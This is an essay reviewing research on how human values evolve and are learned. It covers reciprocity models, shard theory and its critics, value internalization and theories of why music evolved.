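But it is possible to tell the difference without being sure of it. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated populations of 500 agents that met in pairs. In the main examples, half the pairs met only once and the rest met repeatedly. Each agent received an imperfect clue about which kind of pair it was in, and then either played tit for tat or defected throughout. Agents that did better left more offspring. In the first set of simulations, the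 agents drew the best possible conclusion from the clue, and their probability of cooperating when they believed a meeting was a one-off evolved. It began near zero, and each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

In the simulation, an agent who received help gained three times what the helper lost. Agents who thought a meeting was a one-off were wrong 16 per cent of the time. These agents evolved to cooperate 87 per cent of the time when repeated relationships averaged five meetings, and 96 per cent when they averaged ten. When the clues to whether a meeting was a one-off were clearer, agents were wrong only 7 per cent of the time, but they still evolved to cooperate 47 per cent of the time when relationships averaged ten meetings.

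To see why in a simplified case, suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, that repeated relationships last exactly ten meetings, and that the other agent plays tit for tat.

| | They meet once | They meet ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 20 |
| Defect | 3 | 3 |

If there is a 7 per cent chance of meeting again, cooperating earns 0.93 × 2 + 0.07 × 20, or 3.26 on average, while defecting earns 3. Cooperating is better whenever the chance is above one in eighteen. This calculation assumes the other agent cooperates, and the margin is smaller if it might defect. The reasoning is like Pugh's about the puppy, because you lose much less by wasting a kindness than by missing a relationship.

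Delton and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe that a meeting was repeated could evolve. With the same modest benefits, these agents evolved to cooperate in about 60 per cent of one-off meetings and defect in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

### What if a bad start can be put right?

In these simulations, defecting at the first meeting ruins the relationship. According to Raihani and Bshary, critics objected that real people can apologise and forgive, so a bad start would do much less harm. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accepted that this would weaken selection for generosity, but argued that selection would still favour it.

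Zefferman tested this by adding two strategies. One defects at the first meeting, cooperates at the second, and then keeps cooperating for as long as its partner does. The other retaliates only after two defections in a row. When both were present, cooperation in one-off meetings fell well below its starting level in all 750 combinations of costs, benefits and other conditions that he tried, and in most of them it nearly vanished. He also worked out what would happen if agents had no information about whether they would meet again. Cooperating at the first meeting was stable in more than 200 of 250 combinations with the original strategies, in 160 when defectors could repent, and in none with his two new strategies.

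Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty*, replied that their theory predicts this. With Zefferman's new strategies, the best opening move is to defect even when an agent knows the relationship will be long, so it loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one. They had assumed that reciprocity had already evolved, and set out to explain why people who reciprocate are also kind in one-off meetings. This is a fair defence of the model, but it means that uncertainty favours kindness to strangers only if defecting at the start does lasting damage. Experiments need to test whether it does among real people.

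Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) raise a different objection in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, arguing that the agents in this kind of model behave just as unbiased, rational agents would. As the table shows, anyone who wanted only the highest payoff would also cooperate when there was a 7 per cent chance of meeting again. They would defect if the chance fell to zero. The misfiring hypothesis can therefore explain kindness in a truly anonymous game only if people don't quite believe the experimenter, or if they have a motive that continues to work when they do.

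### Competition between groups

The other side thinks that selection favoured kindness in one-off dealings itself, because groups whose members helped each other did better than other groups. Genes alone probably couldn't explain this, since intermarriage soon makes groups genetically similar. Supporters therefore usually argue for cultural group selection. If newcomers adopt local norms, groups can remain different, and the norms of successful groups can spread. People might also have evolved feelings that made cooperative norms easier to follow.

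Raihani and Bshary describe several difficulties with this account. In some models, a tendency to copy the majority makes it harder for helping to evolve. Real people also don't copy blindly, and seem to notice whether copying benefits them. Finally, the theory predicts kindness only to members of one's own group, and participants in an anonymous experiment have no particular reason to assume that the other player is one of them.

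*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that both sides are missing something. Its simulated players could give any part of what they had, and the recipient got twice the amount given. In populations that relied on repeated dealings alone, cooperation often began to spread and then collapsed because of a strategy called ambiguous reciprocity, which returns more than it gets from a stingy partner but less than it gets from a generous one. While everybody was generous, selection barely acted on how players would respond to smaller gifts, so those responses drifted. Ambiguous players could then spread, and players who steadily gave less replaced them. Competition between groups alone did not reliably produce cooperation either, but repeated dealings and group competition together often sustained high levels of cooperation within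 groups.

Efferson and colleagues then ran a one-off version of the game with members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. People who moved first gave more to members of their own group. People who moved second tended to raise the level of giving with members of their own group and lower it with outsiders, as the combined model had predicted. The match is impressive, but it comes from one experiment with two groups, and nobody can check the model's assumptions about how often ancestral groups competed or how many people migrated between them.

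### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull took another approach in 2013. They asked which preferences selection would favour if people could not see each other's preferences. Their answer was a mixture of self-interest and a question that recalls Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. A person with this preference gives each action the value

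(1 − *k*) × actual payoff + *k* × payoff if everyone acted likewise

Here *k* lies between 0 and 1. A person with a *k* of 0 is selfish, and one with a *k* of 1 considers only what would happen if everyone did the same. Alger and Weibull proved that selection favours a *k* equal to the degree of assortment. This is roughly how much more often people with a rare preference deal with each other than they would by chance. If people meet at random, the favoured *k* is 0.

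Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Someone who defects against a cooperator actually gets 5, but would get 1 if everyone defected, so defecting is worth 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*. The other values are calculated in the same way.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
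|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3*k* |
| Defect | 5 − 4*k* | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*k*, that is, when *k* is at least one half. One half is also the degree of assortment between full siblings for a rare inherited preference.

Unlike the misfiring hypothesis, this result shows how selection could favour a moral preference directly. It doesn't easily explain kindness to strangers, though, because assortment among strangers is probably low. In the simulations by Efferson and colleagues, differences between groups accounted for only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies. If *k* were 0.05, defecting against a cooperator would be worth 4.8, while cooperating would be worth only 3.

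Another difficulty is that cooperating with a known defector requires a *k* of only one third. Someone with a *k* of 0.4 would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, the reverse of what most people do. The preference is more realistic if people apply it to a whole policy, such as "help those who help others", rather than to a single move.

### One drive or several?

The parts of fairness often don't appear together, which suggests that fairness isn't a single drive. In a 2015 study by Peter Blake and colleagues, children in seven societies could accept or refuse unequal shares of sweets. By middle childhood, children in all seven were refusing shares that gave them less than a partner. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did older children also refuse shares that gave them more. Objecting to an unfair advantage seems to depend much more on where a child grows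 up than the widespread objection to getting less.

Knoch's participants could recognise unfairness without acting on it, and anger at a stingy offer would not lead a player in the dictator game to give money away. People might give because they sympathise with the other player, want to think well of themselves or are used to sharing. Some of these motives may be built in, and Pugh's three are good candidates. However, nobody has found a mechanism that serves fairness the way the sodium channel on the tongue serves salt appetite.

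Local norms seem to determine which of these motives a situation brings out. When researchers asked Orma herders in Kenya to contribute to a common pot, the herders named the game after *harambee*, the local custom of raising money for projects such as schools. They gave generously, as they would for a school. An Au villager who refuses a large offer may be just as worried about what other people will think, but the worry is about being in someone's debt.

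## Fear of death, and whether genes can fix a value about a learned idea

An Au villager who refuses a generous offer may dread being in debt. Nobody can see or taste a debt, so he had to learn what one was before he could dread it. Genes can hardly have prepared that dread the way they prepared a rat's craving for salt. Fear of death is harder to explain. People who took care to stay alive had more chances to leave descendants, so we would expect a fear of dying to have evolved. But death is also an idea that every child has to learn. Most children understand by about the age of seven that death is permanent, that it comes to everyone and that dead people can't feel or move. How could genes attach fear to an idea that people learn years after birth?

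### An idea with no fixed address

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that genes probably can't directly fix a value about a learned idea. He compared them to engineers who want a computer system to value trees. If the system learns about the world for itself, it will probably form some concept of a tree. But before it has learned anything, the engineers can't know which of its parts will represent trees, so they can't connect those parts to a reward.

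On his account, the human cortex also learns its concepts more or less from scratch. Even the broad area that handles language varies in position from one person to another, and the exact cells that represent death must vary far more. But the nerve cells that leave the eye are in much the same place in everyone, so genes could build a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward. They could not build one that responds whenever a person thinks about death, a swindle or a partner's affair.

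Concepts might end up in predictable places anyway, because every child learns to see edges first, then shapes, then people. Turner replies that people born blind develop a very different arrangement of brain areas. A circuit connected to the place where sighted people represent other people would miss the concept in someone born blind. But blind people care about others too, so such a circuit can't be the main reason anyone does.

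He also invents an example about frogs. Suppose adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, although nothing in the look or feel of the water reveals it. Selection could not easily make frogs fear the undercurrent itself, but it might make them avoid the kind of water in which such currents form, if that water looked different.

Turner first put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at under 4 per cent. He raised it to 30 per cent in 2024, after he and several colleagues found a way to make an artificial neural network learn about a chosen subject in a chosen part of the network. If growing brains do something similar, some ideas may form in roughly predictable places, where genes could target them.

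### How a smile could become a friendship

If genes can't supply most values ready-made, people must build them from something simpler. In Turner and Quintin Pope's account, called shard theory, genes supply a few crude rewards, and each reward strengthens the thoughts that came just before it. Over time this builds up shards, which are learned influences on decisions that become active in situations like those where the rewards occurred.

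CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the research centre in Berkeley where Turner worked, uses friendship as its example. A boy sits next to a classmate and tells a joke, and the classmate smiles. A smile is visible, so genes could plausibly make it rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, including the decision to sit there and the idea of telling a joke. The next day, those thoughts come more easily when the classmate is near.

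After many such days, the effect has spread to related thoughts. The boy saves half his sweets for his friend and works out where the friend will be after school. When he considers how to spend the afternoon, plans that include the friend attract him, and this attraction competes with others, such as the wish to go home and eat. Although smiles trained him, he is pursuing his friend's company, and a machine that showed him smiling faces all day would not interest him much.

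*What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, an online discussion that includes an early version of the theory, adds that people with identical reward circuits would still acquire different values, because different things brought them rewards. The values people acquire early would also affect which ones they accept later. Someone who has learned not to steal may notice that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, could justify robbing a bank. They can reject utilitarianism, use it only for questions such as which charity to support, or adopt a version with a rule against theft. People do reason like this, but almost any theory in which old convictions influence new ones would predict it.

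Shard theory can explain why people avoid death even if they have no special fear of it. A boy can't see his friend, eat or play if he dies, so once he understands death, nearly everything he values gives him a reason to reject plans that might kill him. Avoiding death would then be a by-product of his other values. The theory doesn't easily explain why people lie awake fearing a death they can't prevent, since that fear doesn't help them choose between plans.

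### Miller's reply

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner's argument would also rule out the evolution of spines and retinas, since genes can't inspect those when they're finished either. Such organs evolve because genetic variants that build slightly better versions spread. A brain that responds well to mortal danger could have evolved the same way. Some jumping spiders have extra eyes that face backwards and detect predators, and Miller regards even these as a kind of built-in fear of death. He says our inability to imagine how genes might produce such a fear in people is no evidence that they don't.

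But Turner was asking how a brain develops, not whether selection can shape it. He agreed that selection has made people likely to be afraid when they are in danger, but denied that it did so by building a circuit that responds only to the thought of death. Every baby grows a spine in the same place and is born able to blink, but babies aren't born fearing death or valuing money.

One reply to Miller's essay *The heritability of human values* pointed out that we have only about 25,000 genes for roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells. That is 4 billion connections per gene, so genes can't specify them one by one. But genes could still encode a short rule that produces a large structure. A knitter can make a whole blanket from a few lines of instructions, though not one with a different picture in every square.

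### What twins can tell us

Miller's main evidence was that people's values are partly heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences between people, in a given population, that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers usually estimate it from twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, the extra half is presumably responsible, so doubling the gap gives the effect of all the genes:

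heritability = 2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins)

Suppose the correlation for some political attitude is 0.6 in identical twins and 0.4 in fraternal twins. Heritability is then 0.4. Of the 0.6 correlation between identical twins, 0.4 comes from genes and 0.2 from growing up in the same family. The remaining 0.4 of the variation comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

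This method assumes that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the attitude. If they do, the estimate is too high. It can also be too low, because people often marry someone with similar politics, and their fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genes.

Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which heritability averaged 49 per cent. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent. Other studies have found some heritability for religious belief, moral intuitions, tastes in food and vegetarianism. Growing up in the same family usually made little difference to how similar people were.

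These figures rule out the idea that everyone begins with the same brain and that only experience makes people's values differ, but they don't show whether any value is built in. Heritability measures how much genetic differences contribute to differences between people, so if everyone were born with an equally strong fear of death, its heritability would be zero. Similarly, the number of fingers on a hand has low heritability even though genes build the fingers, because most people who have fewer than five on a hand lost them in accidents.

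A value can also be heritable without being built in. Mathematical ability is heritable, although our ancestors did no algebra. Genes might affect how quickly some part of the brain learns, or how well it remembers a sequence of steps. Similarly, a child who is easily frightened may take warnings about strangers more seriously than a bolder sister, and grow up to favour stricter laws. Here genes affect how each child reacts to experience, but both children still have to learn what a law is.

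Political parties are a useful test because nobody thinks genes contain a list of them. In 2005, John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing reported that genes explained a good deal of the variation in American twins' political attitudes, but much less of the variation in which party they identified with. We would expect this if genes influence broad reactions, such as caution or a liking for novelty, and people learn from their families and neighbours which party to attach those reactions to.

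Miller also argues that shard theory conflicts with how heritability changes with age. He thinks the theory implies that genes set up the reward system before birth and that experience then takes over, so heritability should fall as people grow up. But it often rises, as with intelligence, whose heritability goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Learning could contribute to this rise, however, because older children choose more of their own friends, books and hobbies. A small inherited difference in taste can lead two people into very different experiences, and learning will then widen the gap between them.

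Pope said he expected genes to explain about half of the variation in people's values. He and Turner were making a claim about how genes affect values, which the size of the effect doesn't settle.

### Snakes, flowers and faces

A fear could be ready-made, learned entirely from experience, or something in between. In the third case, genes could supply a crude detector for something the senses can pick up, and the detector could guide what the animal learns.

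The best evidence comes from rhesus monkeys. Those that grew up in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, but most raised in laboratories are not. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka and her colleagues found that young laboratory monkeys quickly became afraid of snakes after watching an older monkey panic at one, and were still afraid three months later.

Mineka and Michael Cook then asked whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They edited videotapes so that a monkey seemed to panic at a toy snake and stay calm beside artificial flowers, or the reverse. Monkeys that saw panic at the snake became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the same panic at the flowers became afraid of neither. In a separate experiment, monkeys learned equally quickly to use the filmed snakes and flowers as signals for food, so the flowers were not simply harder to notice or remember.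 Something in the monkeys made it easier to learn to fear snakes than flowers, but they still had to see another monkey's reaction to learn that fear.

Human babies have a similar head start with faces. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved drawings in front of 40 newborns, who were typically nine minutes old. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple face than the same features in a jumble. Later experiments found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even if these look nothing like faces. This crude preference keeps faces in view while the baby learns to tell one from another, because the top-heavy patterns a newborn sees are mostly faces.

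Death has no sensory pattern that a detector could respond to. But people have built-in alarms for many things that go with dying, such as pain, the panic of being unable to breathe and, in small children, the distress of being left alone. Robinson and Berridge's experiment suggests how such alarms could affect a learned idea. Their rats had to learn what the lever meant, and the cells that represented it were presumably in no fixed place. The lever still became attractive once the rats were short of sodium, because it reminded them of a taste whose value genes control. The thought of death could become frightening in a similar way, through the pain, suffocation or loneliness that people imagine along with it.

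If so, the fear should depend on what people imagine. Virginia Slaughter and Maya Griffiths found some support for this in 2007, when they interviewed 90 children between four and eight. Children who better understood death as a biological event were less afraid of it, even after the researchers allowed for age and general anxiety. If the concept were linked directly to fear, children with a clearer concept should be more afraid. A child who has understood that dead people feel nothing may stop imagining them cold and alone under the ground. This is only a correlation, though, and parents who explain death calmly may have calmer children for other reasons.

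### Values made of words

The neuroscientist Beren Millidge proposes that human values are mainly verbal concepts, such as justice or loyalty, that people pick up from their culture. In his account, the cortex learns by predicting what will come next, including what other people will say. A child who hears thousands of conversations therefore learns that "honest" goes with "good" and "cheat" with "bad". Praise and punishment attach feelings to a few of these words, and the feelings spread to words associated with them.

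In Millidge's account, rewards from the body dominate only when people are hungry, cold or in pain. Comfortable people get little guidance from these rewards, so they ask themselves what they should do and answer with what their culture has taught them. This would explain why people who share one political opinion often share others that have no logical connection to it. Someone who favours one policy keeps hearing it praised alongside another, and comes to like the other as well. Millidge thinks propaganda works the same way, by repeating a new idea next to things people already like.

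Steven Byrnes, whose ideas about the brain influenced both Millidge and shard theory, objects that comfortable people are not short of basic rewards. A person who is warm and well fed still wants to impress friends, and Byrnes puts that desire in the same class as wanting to eat when hungry. He also doubts that words matter so much. Many words have two meanings, and people have no trouble valuing one and not the other. Some people can't easily put their values into words.

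In reply, Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding, and said that by "linguistic" he had meant abstract concepts in general. But he pointed out that people gain status by doing whatever those around them admire, so the same drive can produce a monk in one place and a soldier in another. Byrnes similarly accepted that social rewards probably taught him to value integrity, though he now feels some pull towards acting with integrity even when he is sure nobody would find out.

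They therefore disagree mostly about how much the drive contributes. In 2005 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that male macaques would give up some juice to look at pictures of high-ranking males, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. This supports Byrnes on one point, that an interest in status doesn't require language, although the monkeys must have learned who ranked where.

Byrnes also suggests that wishes about our own desires come largely from the drive for status. For example, someone may like the idea of studying Swahili because it sounds admirable, but never enjoy the studying. Status may explain that case, but it is less convincing for the unwilling addict, who could want to lose his craving for his children's sake even if nobody would admire him for it.

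### Being told that something is bad

In most of the accounts so far, rewards attach feelings to ideas. The essay *Shard theory* compares Pope and Turner's proposal with research in psychology and neuroscience. It notes that the proposal resembles conditioning and objects that the proposal leaves out top-down influences, in which a belief changes what someone values.

Plenty of evidence shows that beliefs do this. The philosopher Carruthers, in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, describes experiments in which people found clean air unpleasant because they expected it to smell of sweat, and enjoyed a wine more when they thought it was expensive. Activity in the brain's reward areas changed too, so the beliefs probably changed what people felt and not only what they said. In another experiment, telling children that "Squarefaces are good" and "Thinfaces are bad" changed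 their attitudes to these invented groups, as measured by an indirect test, but repeatedly pairing a group with pleasant or unpleasant things did not.

Carruthers finds it puzzling that beliefs have so much power over pleasure and pain, which exist to guide behaviour, as vision does. Beliefs have only a slight effect on what people see, and a stronger effect would be dangerous because people would see what they expected rather than what was there.

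He answers that our ancestors needed to acquire their tribe's values quickly. A typical hunter-gatherer tribe had about 1,000 adults, who moved between bands of about 30. Its members liked the same foods and music, feared the same neighbours and enforced the same rules. Anyone who differed risked ridicule or exclusion. Learning through rewards would have been slow, and learning about poison that way could have been fatal. People whose feelings followed what others told them would have done better.

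The same mechanism could turn rules into motives. A child who believes that something is forbidden infers that doing it would be bad, and that belief makes the act feel bad. Carruthers thinks selection would have favoured sincere feeling over calculated obedience, because people can often tell when someone is pretending, and a calculating person gives in to temptation more often.

Carruthers argues that a single general mechanism lets beliefs influence feelings of every kind, rather than a separate one for each kind of value. His reason is that some of its effects are useless. For example, people come to like a thing more simply because they believe they chose it. Placebos also relieve pain, but he doubts that selection favoured this directly. He regards both effects as by-products of the general mechanism.

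The proposal would make Turner's problem much smaller. Genes would need to specify only one connection, from the belief that something is bad to a bad feeling about it, rather than connections to ideas such as death or debt. But children also have to learn the idea of "bad", so it isn't clear how genes could specify a connection to that belief either. Perhaps children learn to feel bad about whatever people call bad because, for years, they have heard the word along with frowns and sharp voices. Ordinary learning from rewards would then explain much of what Carruthers attributes to a special adaptation. He thinks the effects appear too early and too quickly for that, and he knows of little or no evidence for them in other animals. However, it is hard to test whether an animal's feelings change when it is told something.

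### A plastic disc, a feudal lord and an absent caregiver

Pugh treated learned values as shortcuts to built-in ones. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) ask instead how people come to want new things for their own sake.

One way to come to value a thing is to experience it together with a reward. In one experiment, rats saw a visual signal before they received sugar water. Researchers then gave them the sugar water with a dose of lithium chloride that made them ill, which normally puts rats off the food. The rats still pressed a lever to make the signal appear, although no sugar water came with it. They seem to have wanted the signal itself. The value of the salt lever, by contrast, changed with the value of the salt. So a learned value can become independent of the reward that created it, but doesn't always.

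Watching can have a similar effect. Children who saw others receive a reward after a signal later worked to produce the signal, much like children who had received the reward themselves.

People also copy what others want. In another experiment, children between three and five got a plastic disc for each correct answer, which made no difference to how well they did. After they watched other children receive discs, the discs improved their performance. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the children inferred that the others wanted discs and began to want them too. The children may instead have taken the disc as a sign of success, in which case they wanted to do well and used the disc to tell when they had.

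Rigoli and Lennon apply this to the serfs of medieval France. A serf who disobeyed his lord could expect punishment, since the lord ran the local court. Obedience was therefore associated with safety, and in time the serf might value it for itself. His children could learn the same value by hearing about other people's punishments or by copying their parents. If the lord later lost control of the court, the punishments would stop and people would begin to value obedience less, but children would go on copying parents who still valued it. Rigoli and Lennon think this is why values change when a society does, but more slowly. The example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because the serf's values and experiences are partly hypothetical.

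A related problem is why a girl who shares her toys because her father praises her still shares when he is away. Animals usually stop doing things that no longer bring a reward. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) uses a simulation to show how a child might keep sharing without the praise.

The learner moves around a five-by-five grid with a few obstacles. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 from its reward. For the first 6,000 rounds, a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square, so a five-step trip there brings a net gain of 0.175. After the caregiver leaves, the learner gets no reward for the same trip and loses 0.225. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the green square.

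A second learner trained an internal model to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, the model's predictions served as rewards, and the learner kept going to the green square as reliably as if the caregiver had stayed. It could also keep learning, and when it had trained with one obstacle and then faced five, it did better than a copy that had stopped learning. In another version, the caregiver rewarded it for helping a second player reach the square, and it learned to value helping too, which it did by moving a boulder out of the other player's way.

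The model worked only with enough training. With a twelfth of the data, the learner learned to collect internal rewards by going round in loops, and it reached the green square less often. Similarly, a child who has heard too little about why a rule matters might follow it in ways that don't serve its purpose.

The simulation shows only that children could keep a value in this way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assumed that the learner finds a caregiver's approval rewarding, the kind of social drive Byrnes has in mind. The internal model also learned only while the caregiver was present, so the learner could not learn from her absence that the green square no longer mattered. Real children presumably keep learning about approval, so researchers would have to explain why the children's internal rewards don't fade.

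### What would tell these accounts apart

Carruthers predicts that a statement can change feelings without relying on past rewards, and the experiment with the Squarefaces seems to support this. But the children already knew the words "good" and "bad". Researchers could teach some children a new word for "good" by definition alone, and teach others the same word by pairing it with praise and treats. If hearing the word applied to an invented group changed feelings only in the children taught with praise and treats, the effect of such statements would come from rewards.

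Some deaf children whose parents can hear and don't sign have little access to any language in their early years. If Millidge means that values are mainly verbal, his view predicts that these children will be slow to develop them. If he means only that values are abstract concepts, the prediction is weaker, because children can form some abstract concepts without words. Byrnes would expect these deaf children to care about their standing with other children in any case.

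Studying people born unable to feel pain could help explain the fear of death. If the thought of death is frightening because it brings imagined pain to mind, they should fear death less, or fear different things about it. But they would still know what it is like to be short of breath or alone, and they would have heard other people talk about death, so only a large difference would be easy to interpret.

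Twin studies could be more informative if researchers also measured traits that might explain why twins have similar values. Suppose identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how wrong they think it is to eat unclean food. If that gap disappears among people equally prone to disgust, the inherited difference is probably in disgust, and the twins learned the rule. The ideal study would follow identical twins raised in societies with different values. If genes affect how readily people take on local values, a pair might be equally devout about different religions, or one might be a strict believer and the other an equally strict atheist. Very few such twins exist, and nearly all twin studies compare people within a single society, where everyone has been exposed to much the same ideas.

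## The love of music, adaptation or by-product

Staying alive clearly helped our ancestors leave descendants, but it is much harder to see how music did. Darwin could find no use for music in people's daily lives, yet people rank it among their greatest pleasures. Genes could attach pleasure to music more easily than fear to the idea of death, because music is made of sounds, which a simple detector could pick up. But music may also please people by setting off rewards that evolved for other things.

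### Auditory cheesecake

Pugh made the same point about music as about the girl and the puppy, that we should judge a built-in motive by all the behaviour it produces. He suggested that people may enjoy music because of a motive that mainly serves to make them converse and learn language. Perhaps a baby that enjoys the rise and fall of voices listens for longer, learns to talk sooner and also happens to enjoy tunes. If so, knowing how many more descendants our ancestors had because they sang would tell us little about why the motive evolved.

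Pugh wrote two sentences on this idea and gave no evidence for it. The same link with language can also support the opposite conclusion. *Music as a social instrument* recounts Juan Roederer's later proposal that music helped our ancestors survive partly by training them to pick out the musical components of speech.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a fuller by-product theory in his 1997 book *How the Mind Works*, where he called music "auditory cheesecake". People like cheesecake because they evolved to like the sweetness of ripe fruit and the creaminess of fat, and cooks combine the two in a stronger dose than nature provides. Pinker thought musicians do the same with sound, and he listed several systems that music might stimulate, including those that handle the melody of speech, emotional cries, rhythmic movement and the separation of one sound from another.

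One example is how the brain separates sounds. A string that vibrates 200 times a second also produces fainter tones at 400, 600, 800 and so on. The ear receives the tones from everything nearby mixed together, and the brain groups those that fit one series, since they probably come from one source. A second string at 300 also produces tones at 600, 900 and 1,200, so every second tone in its series matches one from the first string. Pinker proposed that hearing this kind of order in sounds is pleasant, and that harmony provides the pleasure in concentrated form. Researchers still disagree about why such notes sound good together.

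Both men named the adaptations and said how music follows from them, as Buss and colleagues ask of anyone who proposes a by-product. Pinker's general idea also has some support from *Preconceptual Spectral and Temporal Cues as a Source of Meaning*, which argues that most of the mechanisms through which music moves listeners did not evolve for music, and that some of them process voices, animal sounds and approaching objects. But his list, which ends with "something else", is easy to extend. Selection could also have improved the combination of mechanisms after people began using it.

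### Courtship, bonding and advertising

Darwin thought that our ancestors first sang to charm the opposite sex, and that language developed from their singing. Research on birds makes the courtship idea plausible. *Simultaneous Cooperation and Competition in the Evolution of Musical Behavior* describes experiments in which recordings of male song attracted female starlings, wrens and flycatchers. Female dunnocks responded most when they were fertile and heard a recording of a complex song by a top-ranking male.

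But people also make music for war, work and mourning, as *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* points out, and children make it too. In seals, baleen whales and some songbirds, males do most of the vocal learning, which is consistent with song serving courtship, but in humans both sexes learn songs. In 2015 Miriam Mosing and colleagues tested Darwin's idea on more than 10,000 Swedish twins and found little sign that musical people had more success with mates. Data on modern Swedes can't show what happened in the distant past, so this is only slight evidence against his idea.

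Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021), in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, argue that music evolved because it strengthens relationships. Monkeys and apes maintain theirs largely by grooming in pairs. A group of 20 contains 190 pairs and a group of 50 contains 1,225, so as our ancestors' groups grew, grooming would have taken up more and more of the day. Laughter bonds several people at once, but it is hard to keep a crowd laughing for long, whereas people can sing and dance together all night.

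Several common features of music seem much more useful to a group than to someone singing alone. With a steady beat, everyone knows when to come in, and with a scale, which rarely has more than seven notes, they know which pitches to expect. Repetition makes a song easier to remember and join.

Savage and colleagues think people first invented simple kinds of music, and that those who were better at joining in then gained more allies and left more descendants. Dairy farming changed human genes in a similar way, because herders who could digest milk as adults did better. Pinker could therefore be right that music began as a by-product, but wrong to deny that people later adapted to it.

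He objected in 2007 that theories of bonding take for granted what they should explain, since nobody would have predicted that dancing relieves tension or that stories bring people together. Samuel Mehr and Max Krasnow added in 2017 that if close bonds helped our ancestors, people could have evolved to form them without music. Savage and colleagues reply that music lets people predict one another's actions, share a goal and enjoy succeeding together. This is a reasonable account of why music bonds people, but it relies on abilities that serve many other purposes, so a supporter of the by-product theory can accept it.

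In a companion article, Mehr and colleagues proposed that music advertises bonds that people have already formed. Allies could deter rivals with a long dance in perfect time, which is harder to fake than a claim of unity because it takes a lot of practice together.

Their explanation of lullabies starts from a conflict between parent and child. Suppose an hour of a mother's attention benefits her baby by *b* and harms its full siblings, including ones not yet born, by *c*. She is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her giving the hour if *b* > *c*. The baby's relatedness to its siblings is only one half, so selection favours its demanding the hour if *b* > ½*c*. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 4, selection favours the baby demanding the hour and the mother refusing it. Babies therefore benefit from checking that they have their mother's attention. Her singing is good evidence,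 since she can't easily talk to somebody else while singing to the baby.

*Music production and its role in coalition signaling* tested the idea about allies by following five hunter-gatherer women on foraging trips in the Republic of Congo. The women were more likely to sing in large groups, especially when they knew the others less well. People might sing this way to advertise their willingness to cooperate, but they might also do it to make friends.

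Other researchers divide the possible uses of music differently. Dunbar (2023), in *The origins and function of musical performance*, treats courtship and the advertising of alliances as offshoots of bonding, while *Three evolutionary functions of human music* proposes defence against predators, obtaining food and preparing for war. So many plausible uses should make us cautious, because Gould and Lewontin complained about how easily such uses can be invented.

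The best physical evidence that music bonds people comes from studies of pain tolerance. According to Savage and colleagues, people can stand more pain after singing or after dancing in time with others, but not if they have taken naltrexone, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids. Dunbar regards these opioids as the main chemical basis of bonding in primates. But he thinks laughter, feasting, storytelling and religious ritual support the same bonding mechanism. So music, like feasting, can strengthen bonds without having evolved to do so.

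### Songs from hundreds of societies

If selection favoured making music, we would expect to find music everywhere. In 2019 Mehr and colleagues searched ethnographic records and found it in all 315 societies they checked. They then analysed 4,709 descriptions of singing from 60 societies. People sang on similar occasions around the world, and singing varied more within societies than between them. The researchers also played recordings from 86 societies to more than 29,000 internet users and asked whether each song was for dancing, healing, soothing a baby or expressing love. The listeners were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They did best with dance songs and hardly better than chance with love songs, which is a small further difficulty for Darwin's courtship theory.

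Savage and colleagues use these data to list 20 widespread occasions for music, and they connect each to social bonding. The connection is easy to accept for weddings and work songs, but they also include art and entertainment, and argue that even someone who listens alone to improve his mood may be using music for a social purpose. In a commentary, Fritz (2021) admires the hypothesis but complains that its breadth will make it hard to test or refute.

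Savage and colleagues also argue that music must meet a more basic need than technologies do, because not every society has the same technologies. But cooking is a technology found in every society, even though people have to learn how to make a fire. If music draws on abilities that all people have, every society could have invented it, or inherited it from a common ancestor and kept it, because people liked it.

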